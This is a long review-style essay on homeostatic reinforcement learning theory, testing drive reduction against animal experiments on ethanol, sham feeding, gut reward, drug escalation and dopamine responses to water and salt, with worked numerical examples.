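In *Effect of ingestion-contingent hypothermia on ethanol self-administration*, rats drank two flavours of ethanol solution. After one flavour they always spent six hours in a warm room, and after the other they spent the same time at ordinary room temperature. They cooled less in the warm room and came to prefer the flavour that preceded it. A later phase indicated that this preference depended on the difference in cooling rather than on a liking for the warm room. The rats' choice of drink therefore reflected a temperature change that came after drinking. But the paper's preferred explanation is that the rats learned to dislike the flavour followed by more cooling, which isn't the same as learning an action that prevents cold.

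If rats learned to press the lever, this would count against a purely reflexive account but would not be strong evidence for drive reduction. Animals also learn to press levers to avoid electric shocks, and a theory that treats cold as merely unpleasant would predict the same result. A more specific test would use rats that are already too warm. If a rat is 2 units above its setpoint, a drop of 4 leaves it 2 units below, for a total discounted drive of 7.6. Pressing for 2 more units of warmth before the drop would raise the total to 16. Drive reduction therefore predicts that a rat with experience of both conditions will press at normal temperature but not when it is too warm, even though the cue predicts the same cold.

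Keramati and Gutkin also argue that incentive salience theory can't explain anticipation, because the rat has no deviation when the cue appears and so κ, the theory's factor for bodily state, stays at 1. This objection seems too strong, since a response that already had value would keep that value with κ at 1. But the theory doesn't explain how warming acquired its value, whereas drive reduction does.

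### Responses that resemble the drug

Some cues produce a conditioned response in the same direction as the drug's own effect, which seems to contradict the idea that conditioned responses compensate for the drug. Eikelboom and Stewart replied to this objection in 1982 by asking where in the body's feedback loop the drug acts.

Ethanol cools the body, and the brain detects the cold and responds by producing heat. A hypothetical second drug could make the temperature sensors signal cold at normal body temperature. The brain would again produce heat, but an observer would call this heat the effect of the drug. In both cases, a cue paired with the drug comes to trigger the brain's response. This learned warming opposes the effect of ethanol but resembles the effect of the second drug. Woods and Ramsay likewise treat the cooling caused by ethanol as the stimulus and the body's correction as the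 response that the cue comes to trigger.

The reply works only if researchers can identify a drug's site of action before they see the conditioned response. Otherwise they could explain a response in either direction by choosing a suitable site afterwards. This is difficult with many drugs because they act at several sites at once.

In a homeostatic learner, a drug that distorts the sensor readings also makes perceived drive differ from real drive. If the sensors are about to read 4 units too low, warming by 2 units in advance reduces the deviation the animal will perceive. But its real temperature would not have fallen, so the warming raises its real drive from 0 to 4.

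## Taste as a stand-in for nourishment

Perceived and real drive can also differ when a healthy animal drinks. A mouse's blood begins to change about ten minutes after it starts drinking, and food can take hours to digest, so most of the fall in drive comes after the animal has moved on to something else. If that fall were the reward, temporal-difference learning would credit whatever the mouse was doing at the time, such as grooming. Discounting would also make the reward negligible for the earlier drinking. If γ is 0.9 per second, a reward ten minutes away keeps less than 10⁻²⁷ of its value.

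Keramati and Gutkin get round the delay with a sensory estimate of the outcome, written K̂. The taste and smell of a drink predict what it will do to the body, and the animal computes its reward from this prediction:

r̂ = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

The internal state changes by the real outcome, from H to H + K. With D = x², an animal that is 3 units short of water and estimates that a drink provides 1 unit gets a reward of 5 as soon as it swallows, even if the liquid contains nothing useful. Such estimates could come from evolution or earlier learning.

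### Where the theorem fails

The proof that reward-seeking limits deviation needs each step to start at the drive where the last one ended. With an estimate, a step ends at D(H + K̂) but the next one starts at D(H + K). The difference is an error,

e = D(H + K) − D(H + K̂)

and the discounted total reward becomes

R̂ = D₀ − (1 − γ)S + (e₀ + γe₁ + γ²e₂ + …)

where S is again the discounted sum of later drives. Maximizing reward still minimizes deviation if the errors add up to the same total under every policy, as they do when every estimate is exact. Otherwise the agent can gain by seeking out errors in its favour.

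Saccharin is sweet but has no calories, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals like it because its taste makes them overestimate how much it will nourish them. Suppose an animal 3 units short of food can choose between food worth 1 unit a mouthful and a saccharin solution that it judges to be just as nourishing. With γ = 0.9, eating three mouthfuls of food gives a total reward of 5 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 1 = 8.51, and then the animal is full. Saccharin never reduces the deficit, so every sip gives a reward of 5. The discounted total is 50, far above the usual cap of D₀, which is 9 here. An agent that maximized this reward would keep choosing saccharin and starve, even with food available.

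Errors that average to zero do less damage. With a squared drive, they lower the average reward of each drink by their variance. This works like a fixed penalty per drink, so it favours a few large drinks over many small ones.

The delay can also make an animal drink too much, a problem Keramati and Gutkin's simulations avoid by letting water change the internal state at once. Suppose an animal 3 units short drinks 1 unit a minute and absorbs each unit ten minutes later. If it judges its thirst by its blood alone, it will have drunk 12 units by the time its blood reaches the setpoint, and will end up 9 units above it. Thirsty animals normally stop well before that. So besides estimating the next mouthful, an animal needs to keep a forecast of its internal state that includes what it has swallowed but not yet absorbed.

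### By mouth or by tube

In 1952 Neal Miller and Marion Kessen tested whether food rewards a rat that can't taste it. Hungry rats in a T-shaped maze received milk on one side and a salt solution on the other, either by mouth or through a tube into the stomach. Rats learned to choose the milk even when it went straight into the stomach, but milk by mouth was the stronger reward. Keramati and Gutkin cite this experiment to support their remark that stomach feeding sometimes fails to reward, but the experiment found that stomach feeding was rewarding.

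The result fits Hull's theory better than a reward computed from taste alone. In related experiments, rats were less hungry just after 14 cc of milk was put into their stomachs, and less hungry still just after drinking that amount. The reward was therefore larger when the immediate drop in hunger was larger. The sensory estimate could explain this only if it included signals from the stomach as well as the mouth.

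David McFarland's 1969 experiment supports the sensory estimate more clearly. As Keramati and Gutkin describe it, thirsty birds learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water, by mouth for one group and through a stomach tube for the other. Both groups stopped pecking the green key. The birds that drank the water pecked the yellow key more and more, then tapered off. The birds with tubes never learned to peck it, although each peck would have relieved their thirst. McFarland also gave some birds part of their water by each route, and they stopped pecking after the same total amount whatever the proportions.

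In the simulation of this experiment, water delivered by tube has an estimate of zero, so an agent with a tube gets no reward from pecking the yellow key. An agent that drinks pecks more as it learns what the key delivers, then less as it reaches its setpoint. If half of each unit goes through the tube, the agent senses only 0.5 units, and a peck at a deviation of 3 gives a reward of 9 − 6.25 = 2.75 instead of 5. Keramati and Gutkin therefore predict that animals will peck more slowly and take longer to fill up when more of their water bypasses the mouth. Because they set the estimate to zero themselves, the simulation shows that a missing taste would be enough to produce McFarland's result, but not that it was the cause.

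In sham feeding, an animal tastes food that never nourishes it. SSIB's *Ingestive Classics*, a series of commentaries on research into eating and drinking, describes how James Gibbs and his colleagues used the method in 1973. They fitted rats with an opening in the stomach so that a liquid diet drained out after the rats swallowed it. They expected larger meals because the food could no longer reach the intestine and release cholecystokinin, a hormone they thought ends meals. Sham-fed rats do eat far more than usual. In the homeostatic model, they keep eating because their deficit never shrinks and every mouthful keeps its full value.

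| Procedure | Sensed amount (K̂) | Real amount (K) | Reward at deviation 3 | Deviation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal drinking or eating | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Half by mouth, half by tube | 0.5 | 1 | 2.75 | 2 |
| Stomach tube only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sham feeding or saccharin | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Gibbs's hormone account explains the large meals equally well. It also fits the need for a forecast, because cholecystokinin enters the blood while most of the meal is still undigested, so an animal could use the hormone to predict the nourishment to come. Satiety, like reward, would then depend on an early stand-in for nourishment, and the model would be wrong to make satiety depend only on the real internal state.

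### Reward from the gut

Taste doesn't seem to be the only source of reward in sugar. In 2008, Ivan de Araujo and his colleagues studied mice that lacked a protein needed to taste sweetness. The mice came to prefer sugar water to plain water, and drinking it raised dopamine in the striatum. Sucralose, a sweetener without calories, had neither effect on them. Keramati and Gutkin cite the experiment as a case in which animals adjust their estimates to the true nutritional value of what they eat.

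Evidence of this kind goes back to the 1960s. Sclafani (2016), in *Garvin L. Holman and Post-Oral Flavor Preference Conditioning*, recounts how Holman let hungry rats drink a flavoured saccharin solution for five minutes and then pumped an eggnog diet into their stomachs. On other days the rats drank a different flavour and received only water. When Holman offered both flavours without any infusion, the flavour paired with eggnog made up about 65% of what the rats drank during the first 20 minutes. Both solutions contained saccharin, so sweetness can't explain the preference.

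Holman meant the experiment as a test of drive reduction, but later results fit that idea less well. In 1988 Sclafani and Nissenbaum gave rats as much ordinary food as they wanted and paired one flavour with infusions of a starch-based carbohydrate. The rats developed a 96% preference for that flavour. If reward is the reduction of a deficit, a rat at its setpoint should find extra energy mildly punishing. These rats burned energy all day and so must often have been slightly below their setpoints, but a small deficit seems a poor explanation for a preference much stronger than that of Holman's hungry rats.

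Mice also learned to prefer a flavour paired with a molecule that resembles glucose but provides no energy, and did not learn to prefer one paired with fructose, which does provide energy. Sclafani attributes this to SGLT1, a protein in the intestine that binds glucose but not fructose. So for sugar, the gut signal is also a stand-in for nourishment. It comes later than taste and is harder to trigger without reducing the animal's energy deficit, but an experimenter can still do so.

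Water is a cleaner case because researchers can track the regulated quantity in the blood. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, recorded dopamine cells in the midbrains of thirsty mice. About 22% of the cells became active while the mice licked, and 39% began responding about ten minutes after the mice started drinking, when the bottle was already gone. Salty water that would dehydrate the mice produced the early response but not the late one. Water infused into the stomach produced the late response without any licking, and this response was smaller in mice that weren't thirsty.

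Grove and colleagues then separated flavour from hydration. When a mouse licked one flavoured solution, a pump put an equal volume of water into its stomach. When it licked another flavour, the pump delivered saline. After three one-hour sessions with each, the mice strongly preferred the flavour that came with water. In another version, the mice could drink for only ten minutes, and the researchers silenced the dopamine cells for the rest of the hour. These mice learned no preference. The cells had worked normally while the mice were drinking, so learning depended on their activity afterwards.

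Weber and Yee (2025), in *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning*, conclude that the signal that sustains reinforcement for food arises during digestion and below awareness. They treat signals that arise after swallowing as the primary reward, which depends on the animal's internal state and goals. Taste and other early signals are "secondary and proxy rewards" that help animals learn and plan ahead but can't sustain a behaviour on their own. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, by contrast, the taste-based estimate determines the reward, and digestion only changes the internal state.

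*The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* takes a position closer to Keramati and Gutkin's. It accepts that gut signals change how rewarding a flavour is, but says they are not the main reward. It argues that food entering the stomach acts too slowly for each portion to reward a particular action, and that stomach feeding reinforces actions only when the volumes are large. If so, Miller and Kessen's finding would be an exception that depends on volume.

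Experiments on bar pressing mostly support this view. Epstein and Teitelbaum reported in 1962 that rats would press a bar to feed themselves through a tube, but the tube ran through the nose and throat, and the diet was cold. Holman found that rats pressed much less when the diet was warm or the tube bypassed the throat. A few still fed themselves this way, but they licked and gnawed the bar as if eating it. When he used a retracting bar, which they had little chance to lick, the rats didn't press for food. They did press if each infusion came with a weak saccharin solution, although they wouldn't press for the saccharin alone.

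In more recent experiments, mice licked a dry metal spout to receive infusions of fat or glucose. They adjusted their licking to the fat's concentration so that they took in roughly the same number of calories each hour. Sclafani objects that licking a spout stimulates the mouth, much as gnawing the bar did for Holman's rats. He proposes repeating the experiment with a retractable bar to test whether gut signals can reinforce an action without stimulation of the mouth.

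### How a late signal could correct an early estimate

Holman's results suggest that an animal learns a flavour's value from gut signals, and that the flavour then rewards the action because it arrives soon enough. This also solves the problem of the grooming mouse if the brain links late signals from the body to recent flavours and ignores most other recent events. Grove and colleagues used flavours because earlier attempts to make animals work for stomach infusions of fluid alone had failed.

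The simplest correction rule moves the estimate part of the way towards the real effect after each meal:

K̂ ← K̂ + α(K − K̂)

Yoshida and colleagues allow for this general kind of error correction. Suppose an animal first estimates that a sip of saccharin is worth 1 unit, and α is 0.2. After five corrections the estimate is 0.33, and at a deviation of 3 the reward has fallen from 5 to about 1.9. With more experience the animal should lose interest, and the starvation policy would stop yielding reward. Jeff Beeler and colleagues reported in 2012 that taste without nutrition does not sustain the reinforcing effect of food.

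But some preferences don't fade on this schedule. Sclafani and Nissenbaum's rats still preferred their flavour after the infusions had stopped, in tests lasting 4 to 40 days. The rats were also eating ordinary food, so they may have had no good way to tell that the flavour no longer supplied energy. Even so, a preference that forms in days and lasts for weeks would be hard to explain with a rule that corrects estimates equally fast in both directions.

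Rewarding both taste and rehydration also risks counting the same drink twice. If a thirsty animal receives 5 for the taste and another 5 for the later rehydration, its total reward is 10 for a fall in drive of 5. Accurate accounting would add only the difference when the real effect arrives, D(H + K̂) − D(H + K). This is −5 for a sip of saccharin at a deviation of 3, which cancels the early reward. It is zero for plain water whose effect the animal judged correctly, and +5 for water by tube, which the animal never tasted.

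Grove and colleagues' recordings don't fit that scheme. The mice had drunk water all their lives, so they should have had good estimates of its effect. Ordinary drinking should therefore have produced little late activity, and a stomach infusion should have produced a lot. Instead, the late response was about equally strong after both. Some prediction error might remain even after normal drinking, because a mouse may be poor at predicting an effect ten minutes ahead. But the similar responses suggest that these cells signal rehydration itself, and the brain could use that signal either as a reward or to update its estimate of water's effect.

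Changing the animal's need after training could distinguish the two possibilities. Suppose a thirsty mouse learns to prefer a flavour that came with water, and the experimenter then gives it all the water it wants. If the mouse has stored a reward value for the flavour, it should still prefer it. If the mouse has instead learned to expect 1 unit of water from the flavour, the flavour's value at the setpoint is −1. The mouse should then prefer the flavour that came with saline, as long as it expects that flavour to have little effect on its water balance.

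### Palatability as a higher setpoint

Corrected estimates can't explain why people eat foods rich in fat, sugar or salt when they aren't hungry, because these foods do contain energy and people have plenty of experience with them. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that such foods bring a bonus, T, that doesn't depend on drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

The idea that taste stands in for nourishment is based partly on evidence that stimulating opioid receptors in the striatum makes animals eat more, especially high-fat food. In a simulation of this idea, an agent that started 50 units below its setpoint ate ordinary food until it reached the setpoint. With tastier food of the same energy content, it ate more and settled above the setpoint. When both foods were available, it preferred the tastier one and again settled above the setpoint.

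The size of the overshoot follows from a few lines of algebra. Let x be the animal's shortfall, which is negative when it is above its setpoint, and let D = x². Then

r = x² − (x − K)² + T = 2Kx − K² + T

Now take an animal that receives no bonus but has a setpoint s units higher. Its shortfall is x + s, so its reward for the same food is

2K(x + s) − K² = 2Kx − K² + 2Ks

The two rewards are equal if 2Ks = T, which gives s = T/(2K). If a mouthful contains K = 1 unit of energy and brings a bonus of T = 4, the animal behaves as if its setpoint were s = 2 units too high. When it is at its real setpoint, the next mouthful gives a reward of −1 + 4 = 3, and the one after gives −3 + 4 = 1. A third would give −5 + 4 = −1, so the animal stops eating 2 units above its real setpoint.

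Keramati and Gutkin infer that richer foods cause less overshoot, because K is in the denominator of T/(2K). A mouthful with 2 units of energy and the same bonus raises the effective setpoint by only 1. This assumes a fixed bonus per mouthful, which implies that an animal will overeat more if it takes smaller bites. If the bonus instead grows in proportion to the amount eaten, T/(2K) is the same for large and small mouthfuls. Varying the portion size of a single food would show which assumption is right.

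The bonus also lets an agent gain reward by burning energy just to make room for more food, which the original reward prevents. An agent at its setpoint that burns 1 unit of energy gets a reward of −1, then earns 1 + 4 = 5 by eating the tasty food. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total is −1 + 4.5 = 3.5.

*In defense of pleasure* (Sung and Small, 2025) rejects the idea that the pleasure of eating drives obesity. It argues that a regular unhealthy diet makes people less sensitive to the internal signals that normally set the value of food. Keramati and Gutkin show that the bonus has the same effect as underestimating one's internal state by T/(2K). Either way, the animal acts hungrier than it is, which makes the two explanations hard to tell apart. An experimenter could distinguish them by switching the animal to plain food. It should still overeat if it misjudges its energy level, but not if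 the bonus caused the overeating.

### Drugs that move the setpoint

Drugs can reward an animal without being tasted. Sclafani describes rats that had learned to press a bar for a liquid diet by mouth and then received infusions into the stomach instead. Those that got the diet gradually stopped pressing over ten sessions, while those that got morphine kept pressing. If reward always required an estimate based on taste, the rats given morphine should have stopped too. A homeostatic account of drugs therefore has to assume that they act on an internal variable that the brain senses directly.

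Keramati, Gutkin, the addiction researcher Serge Ahmed and their colleagues built such a model for cocaine in 2017. In the model, cocaine is rewarding because it quickly moves an internal variable towards its setpoint. Repeated use also slowly raises the setpoint, which takes a long time to come back down. The same dose then leaves the animal further from its setpoint than before, so the animal takes more. Yoshida and colleagues describe the model as an allostatic extension of the theory that combines two explanations of addiction, that animals take the drug for its reward and that they take it to relieve the bad state that follows when it wears off.

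The model addresses an experiment that Ahmed and George Koob published in 1998. Rats that could give themselves cocaine for one hour a day took a steady amount, while rats with six hours of access a day took more and more over the following days, even in the first hour of each session.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a moving setpoint produces this pattern. In it, a drug-free rat starts 3 units below its setpoint, and the drug wears off at 2 units an hour. Each unit taken raises the next day's setpoint by 0.1, and between sessions the setpoint falls back by up to 0.5, but never below its original level.

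| Daily access | Day 1 intake | Day 2 intake | Day 3 intake | First hour, days 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5, 5, 5 |
| 6 hours | 15 | 16 | 17.1 | 5, 6, 7.1 |

With one hour of access, the rat takes 3 units of cocaine to reach its setpoint and 2 more to stay there. This raises the setpoint by 0.5, but it returns to its original level overnight. With six hours, the rat takes 15 units, which raises the setpoint by 1.5, and the setpoint falls by only a third of that overnight. By the third day, the drug-free rat is 5.1 units below its setpoint, and its first unit of cocaine gives a reward of 9.2 instead of 5.

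A rat may escalate its drug intake because its setpoint has risen or because each dose has become weaker. Only a raised setpoint should leave it with a larger deficit even after the drug has gone. A rat that took the future rise into account would have reason to take less, because under the theorem it must count that rise as an increase in drive. The escalation therefore suggests that the rat either doesn't foresee the rise or discounts it heavily.

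Keramati and Gutkin (2014) made a prediction that could test whether drug-taking follows drive reduction at all. They simulated an agent that received 1 gram per lever press in the first hour and 0.125 grams in the second. The agent still expected a full gram, so it waited as long as usual before its next press, and by then its deficit was too large for the smaller dose to correct. It pressed in a quick burst until it had caught up, then settled into a higher steady rate than before. In an older kind of model, where the animal presses only when its level falls below the setpoint, it goes straight to the higher rate without a burst. Animals often respond in bursts when a reward shrinks or disappears, so a burst alone would be weak evidence. But drive reduction predicts a burst of about eight presses, the number needed to replace one full dose.

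## Tests against dopamine recordings

Lever pressing and drinking show only the outcome of an animal's valuations, but recordings from dopamine cells may show the reward signal itself. If reward is a fall in drive and these cells signal the prediction error, the same fluid should excite them in one internal state and suppress them in another. For example, salty water should excite them in a mouse that lacks sodium and suppress them in a mouse that lacks water. If each fluid had a fixed reward instead, the cells would respond the same way in both mice.

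Dopamine should also depend on what the mouse expects. If the mouse expects a drop to reduce its drive by 5 and the drop reduces it by 3, the prediction error is −2, so dopamine should dip even though the drive fell.

### Water and salt in the same mice

Ozawa, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible value coding in the mesolimbic dopamine system*, ran this test on mice that licked a spout for single 10-microlitre drops, which became available at unpredictable times, about every 20 seconds. The researchers first restricted the mice's water. Next they gave the mice an injection that made their kidneys excrete sodium, then put them on a sodium-free diet with water. Finally they restricted water again to see whether the original responses returned.

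In each phase, a drop could be plain water or a solution of 300 or 750 mM sodium chloride. The weaker solution is about half as salty as seawater, and the stronger one is somewhat saltier. An optical fibre picked up a fluorescent signal from dopamine cells in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain. In a second experiment, another sensor measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum. The experiments used 30 mice in all.

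When the mice were thirsty, water increased the activity of their dopamine cells. Strong salt increased it briefly and then pushed it below its starting level. When the mice were short of sodium, salt excited the cells and water suppressed them. The original pattern returned in the third phase, which a slow drift in the recordings couldn't explain. Dopamine release and licking followed the same course. Thirsty mice kept licking when they got water but stopped at once when they got salt.

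These responses appeared within seconds, long before the mice could have absorbed the fluid, so they must have depended on a sensory estimate of the drop. (Grove and colleagues recorded separate, slower responses after absorption.) The licking results support the same conclusion. When Ozawa and colleagues blocked sodium channels on the tongue with the drug amiloride, the mice that lacked sodium no longer licked more for salt.

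The reversals were statistically significant, but the main text gives no effect sizes, so their direction is clearer than their strength. The dopamine signal also rose and fell with licking in every phase, so part of it could reflect the movement rather than the value of the drop. *Dopamine dynamics in nucleus accumbens across reward-based learning* reduces this worry. It compared trials in which thirsty mice licked similarly but only sometimes received water, and found a dopamine signal specific to the water. This signal was much smaller in sated mice. Other movements, such as facial expressions, could still have contributed.

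### How the simulation compares

Ozawa and colleagues also simulated the experiment with a homeostatic learner that had two internal variables, water and sodium, and could either drink or do nothing. Some of the same researchers had used this kind of model in 2022, when Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita simulated how animals seek salt. The newer study compares the model's prediction errors with dopamine recordings.

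An example with invented amounts shows how a single drive can produce the reversal. Let D = (x₁⁴ + x₂⁴)^(1/2), where x₁ and x₂ are the deviations in water and sodium. Suppose every drop adds 1 unit of water. Plain water also dilutes the body's sodium by 1 unit, while the weak solution adds 2 units of sodium and the strong one adds 4. A thirsty mouse is 4 units short of water, and a sodium-depleted mouse is 4 units short of sodium, so both start with a drive of 16. Plain water leaves the thirsty mouse 3 units short of water and 1 unit short of sodium. Its drive falls from 16 to about 9.1, so the reward is about 6.9.

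The table sets these rewards beside the prediction errors in Ozawa and colleagues' simulation.

| Fluid | Thirsty mouse: reward in the example | Thirsty mouse: simulated error | Sodium-depleted mouse: reward in the example | Sodium-depleted mouse: simulated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 6.9 | Positive | −9.0 | Negative |
| 300 mM salt | 6.2 | Smaller positive | 11.9 | Modest positive |
| 750 mM salt | −2.4 | Negative | 15.0 | Large positive |

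Ozawa and colleagues describe the match between their simulation and the recordings as qualitative. The model reproduces the direction of the responses, but nobody has shown that it predicts their size. Even the direction is fairly easy to reproduce with nine adjustable numbers: two exponents, two setpoints, two rates at which water and sodium run down, a learning rate, a discount factor and a number that controls how consistently the learner picks the better action. The modeller also has to choose how each of three fluids changes each of two variables. Some of the pattern doesn't depend on these choices, however. If water dilutes sodium, then water must be punishing for a mouse that lacks only sodium, whatever the exponents.

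The simulation also differed from the experiment by offering only one fluid in each test. The real mice could get any of the three and couldn't tell which was coming. In the example, a thirsty mouse that had learned the average value of a drop would expect 3.6. A drop worth nothing would then produce an error of −3.6, so a dip after salt doesn't prove that the salt increased the mouse's drive. The salt may only have been worse than the alternatives. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by giving salt to a mouse that had no reason to expect any fluid. A worthless drop should then leave dopamine unchanged, while one that increased drive should still suppress it.

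### Salt and the signal for salt

Ozawa and colleagues' mice had practised drinking salt while depleted of sodium before testing. Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016) examined what happens without such practice in *Physiological state gates acquisition and expression of mesolimbic reward prediction signals*. They measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of rats that received a concentrated salt solution, sometimes after a cue. The response to the salt itself changed when the rats became short of sodium, even without earlier experience of salt in that state. But the cue came to evoke dopamine only after extensive training while the rats were depleted, when the salt was appetitive. After that training, the response to the cue depended on the rats' current sodium balance.

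Drive reduction predicts the dopamine response to the salt if rats have an inborn estimate of how a salty taste affects the body. The response to the cue fits a model-free learner that treats "depleted" and "not depleted" as different states and has to learn the cue's value in each. If the rats had computed the cue's value from the outcome it predicted, dopamine should have responded to the cue the first time they were depleted.

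That makes the result hard to reconcile with Robinson and Berridge's experiment, in which newly depleted rats approached the salt lever at once. If a dopamine response to the cue makes a rat approach it, these rats approached before that response should have appeared. Perhaps another signal drove the approach, or perhaps a lever that a rat can sniff and bite triggers a dopamine response sooner than other cues do. Recording dopamine during the lever experiment would show which explanation is right.

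Cone and colleagues also found that the cue acquired no prediction signal when the rats disliked the salt. An animal that learns from drive reduction should treat such a cue as a warning, and its dopamine should dip when the cue appears. But a missing dip is weaker evidence than a missing rise would be, because dopamine cells already fire slowly and have little room to slow further, so a small dip is easy to miss.

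Duriez, Bergerot, Cone, Gutkin and colleagues (2023) came closer to a quantitative test in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*. They modelled a learner with a single internal variable, sodium, and fitted the model to drinking behaviour. They then compared the model's prediction errors with dopamine responses without refitting it. They conclude that the model describes quantitatively how the dopamine response to sodium falls with satiety and rises with deprivation.

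Fitting the model to behaviour and then predicting dopamine is a better procedure than fitting it to the recordings, but Duriez and colleagues fitted only one behavioural number. It was the share of potassium solution in what depleted rats drank during a ten-minute choice between potassium and sodium, which was 0.1. From it they estimated six quantities: the setpoint, the learning rate, the tendency to explore, the effect of a drink, the loss of sodium between trials and the cost of drinking. Many combinations of these quantities will produce the same share, so the fit can't show that any one combination is right.

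Two of the model's successes also come from its assumptions. Rats respond to sodium the first time they taste it while depleted, and Duriez and colleagues give the learner an inborn estimate of sodium's effect because of this finding. Rats like lithium chloride as much as sodium chloride, and the learner values them equally because both salts start with the same estimate. The shared estimate leads to a new prediction. Lithium doesn't replace sodium, so a rat that drinks lithium while depleted should lower its estimate and respond less to sodium as well. The test would be awkward to run because lithium makes rats ill, which could itself put them off salt.

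The model can't address Cone and colleagues' findings about cues, because its equations contain only action values and the estimated effects of tastes. It also leaves out fluids that make a deficit worse. Ozawa and colleagues added a second internal variable partly to cover such fluids.

### What happens as the deficit closes

A salt-depleted rat that keeps receiving salt passes through every level of deficit on its way to the setpoint. In the preprint *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch*, Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026) tracked dopamine during this process within a single session. They infused either a strong or a weak salt solution directly into the rats' mouths. The infusions evoked eager behaviour and dopamine release only in depleted rats. Both responses faded during the session with the strong solution, but not with the weak one.

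The weak solution controls for learning. Dopamine responses also shrink when an animal comes to expect a reward, so a decline over many infusions might have had nothing to do with sodium. But the rats on the weak solution had the same chance to learn to expect the infusions, and their responses lasted. In the rats that reached satiety, responses changed only after the animals had received about as much sodium as depletion typically removes, which is where a setpoint should lie.

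The change was abrupt, with dopamine falling just before behaviour. A squared drive predicts a more gradual change. If a rat is 4 units short of sodium and each infusion adds 1 unit, successive infusions give rewards of 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1. If drive is the size of the deficit, every infusion is worth 1 until the rat reaches its setpoint, and the next is worth −1. The abrupt change therefore fits a linear drive better, but with a linear drive the theory would no longer explain why deprivation makes an outcome more valuable. A squared drive could still produce an abrupt change if the rat's sense of its sodium level updates suddenly, for instance when the gut signals that the salt has arrived.

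### Hunger, thirst and their cues

Dopamine responses to water also depend on need. Hsu, Bazzino and colleagues (2020), in *Thirst recruits phasic dopamine signaling through subfornical organ neurons*, linked thirst's effect on dopamine to the subfornical organ, a small brain region that detects changes in the body's fluid balance. Stimulating its thirst-promoting cells makes an animal drink. But in experiments that Ozawa and colleagues cite, switching those cells off didn't excite dopamine cells.

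This is a problem for the simplest version of the theory. If the thirst cells signal drive, silencing them reduces drive and should count as a reward. The version with a sensory estimate avoids the problem, because an animal that tastes nothing computes no reward, no matter how much its thirst has eased.

Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, asked whether a need affects only the cues relevant to it. In this preprint from Zachary Knight's laboratory, mice learned that one tone meant they could collect a food pellet and another meant they could collect water. When the 11 mice were thirsty, activity in their dopamine cells rose by 8.4 standard deviations after the water tone and 4.4 after the food tone. When they were hungry, it rose by 7.6 after the food tone and 4.6 after the water tone.

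The researchers then stimulated AgRP cells, which promote hunger, in mice that had eaten and drunk as much as they wanted. The average response of a dopamine cell to the food tone rose from 2.4 to 6.1, above the 3.6 recorded after a night without food. The response to the water tone didn't change significantly. Hunger therefore strengthens the response to the food cue in particular, as drive reduction requires, rather than simply making dopamine cells more excitable.

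In thirsty mice, 62% of the 69 recorded cells responded to both tones, and in hungry mice, 72% of 84 did. This result fits a single prediction error for overall drive better than it fits Millidge and colleagues' proposal of a separate error for each kind of reward, although a cell could carry a mixture of several errors.

Other details fit the theory less well. Mice with free access to food and water still responded to both tones, although neither food nor water should be worth much at the setpoint. They had learned the tones while hungry and thirsty, so some of the old value may have persisted. In thirsty mice, the pellet itself evoked as large a response as the water. Mamaligas and colleagues found that thirsty mice completed only 28% of the food trials, so the completed trials may have been the ones when the mice were hungriest.

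Experimenters could also stimulate AgRP cells to test whether hunger lowers the value of water, as it does under the drive used above but not under a plain sum of squares. Stimulation would make thirsty mice hungry without changing their water balance, and the experimenters could see whether the mice's response to the water tone shrank.

A different result suggests that a single variable for energy is too simple. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats fill up on either food or sucrose solution and then choose between them. Dopamine fell for whichever the rats had just consumed, and after they had eaten food, it rose for sucrose. Both provide energy, so if energy were the only need, eating food should have made sucrose less rewarding too. A homeostatic modeller would have to treat the two as serving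 partly different needs and find independent evidence for those needs, since otherwise a new internal variable could explain any preference.

### Whether the recordings favour drive reduction

The reversals are strong evidence against a fixed reward for each fluid, but much weaker evidence for drive reduction specifically. Zhang and colleagues' account of incentive salience and the proposal of separate values weighted by need also allow an outcome's value to depend on the animal's state. A response can even reverse when no need has changed. *Dopamine activity encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus* reports that the dopamine response to sucrose changes after animals learn to find its taste aversive.

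The simulations by Ozawa et al. and Duriez et al. used only drive reduction, so they don't show whether it does better than the older rule that multiplies need by amount. In the example with three fluids, the two rules seem easy to tell apart. The thirsty mouse has no sodium deficit, so under the multiplicative rule the salt has no effect and every fluid has the same value, 8. Drive reduction gives the strong solution a value of −2.4, in line with the dip in dopamine that Ozawa et al. recorded.

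But the −2.4 depends on a drop so large that it pushes sodium 4 units past its setpoint. A real drop of 10 microlitres weighs about 0.01 g, and the mice weighed 20 to 25 g. For such small amounts, the two rules give nearly the same value. If all the amounts in the example were 100 times smaller, the strong solution would be worth about 0.08 to the thirsty mouse under either rule, so dopamine shouldn't dip at all. Drive reduction and the multiplicative rule can both still explain the dip if dehydration has already raised the sodium concentration in the mouse's blood above its setpoint, or if strong salt counts as a loss of water.

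Doses large enough to overshoot the setpoint would distinguish drive reduction from the multiplicative rule. An experimenter could adapt Bazzino and colleagues' method by mixing weak and strong doses within a session. Drive reduction predicts that, as a depleted rat approached the setpoint, the strong dose would become punishing while the weak one was still rewarding. Under the multiplicative rule, both would stay rewarding until the deficit was gone.

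### The brief rise and the stimulation experiments

Ozawa and colleagues recorded a short burst of activity before the dip in thirsty mice. Their simulation, which computes one error per drink, doesn't produce this burst. They saw the same burst when mice tasted bitter quinine. Some researchers attribute such bursts to dopamine cells that respond to anything striking, good or bad.

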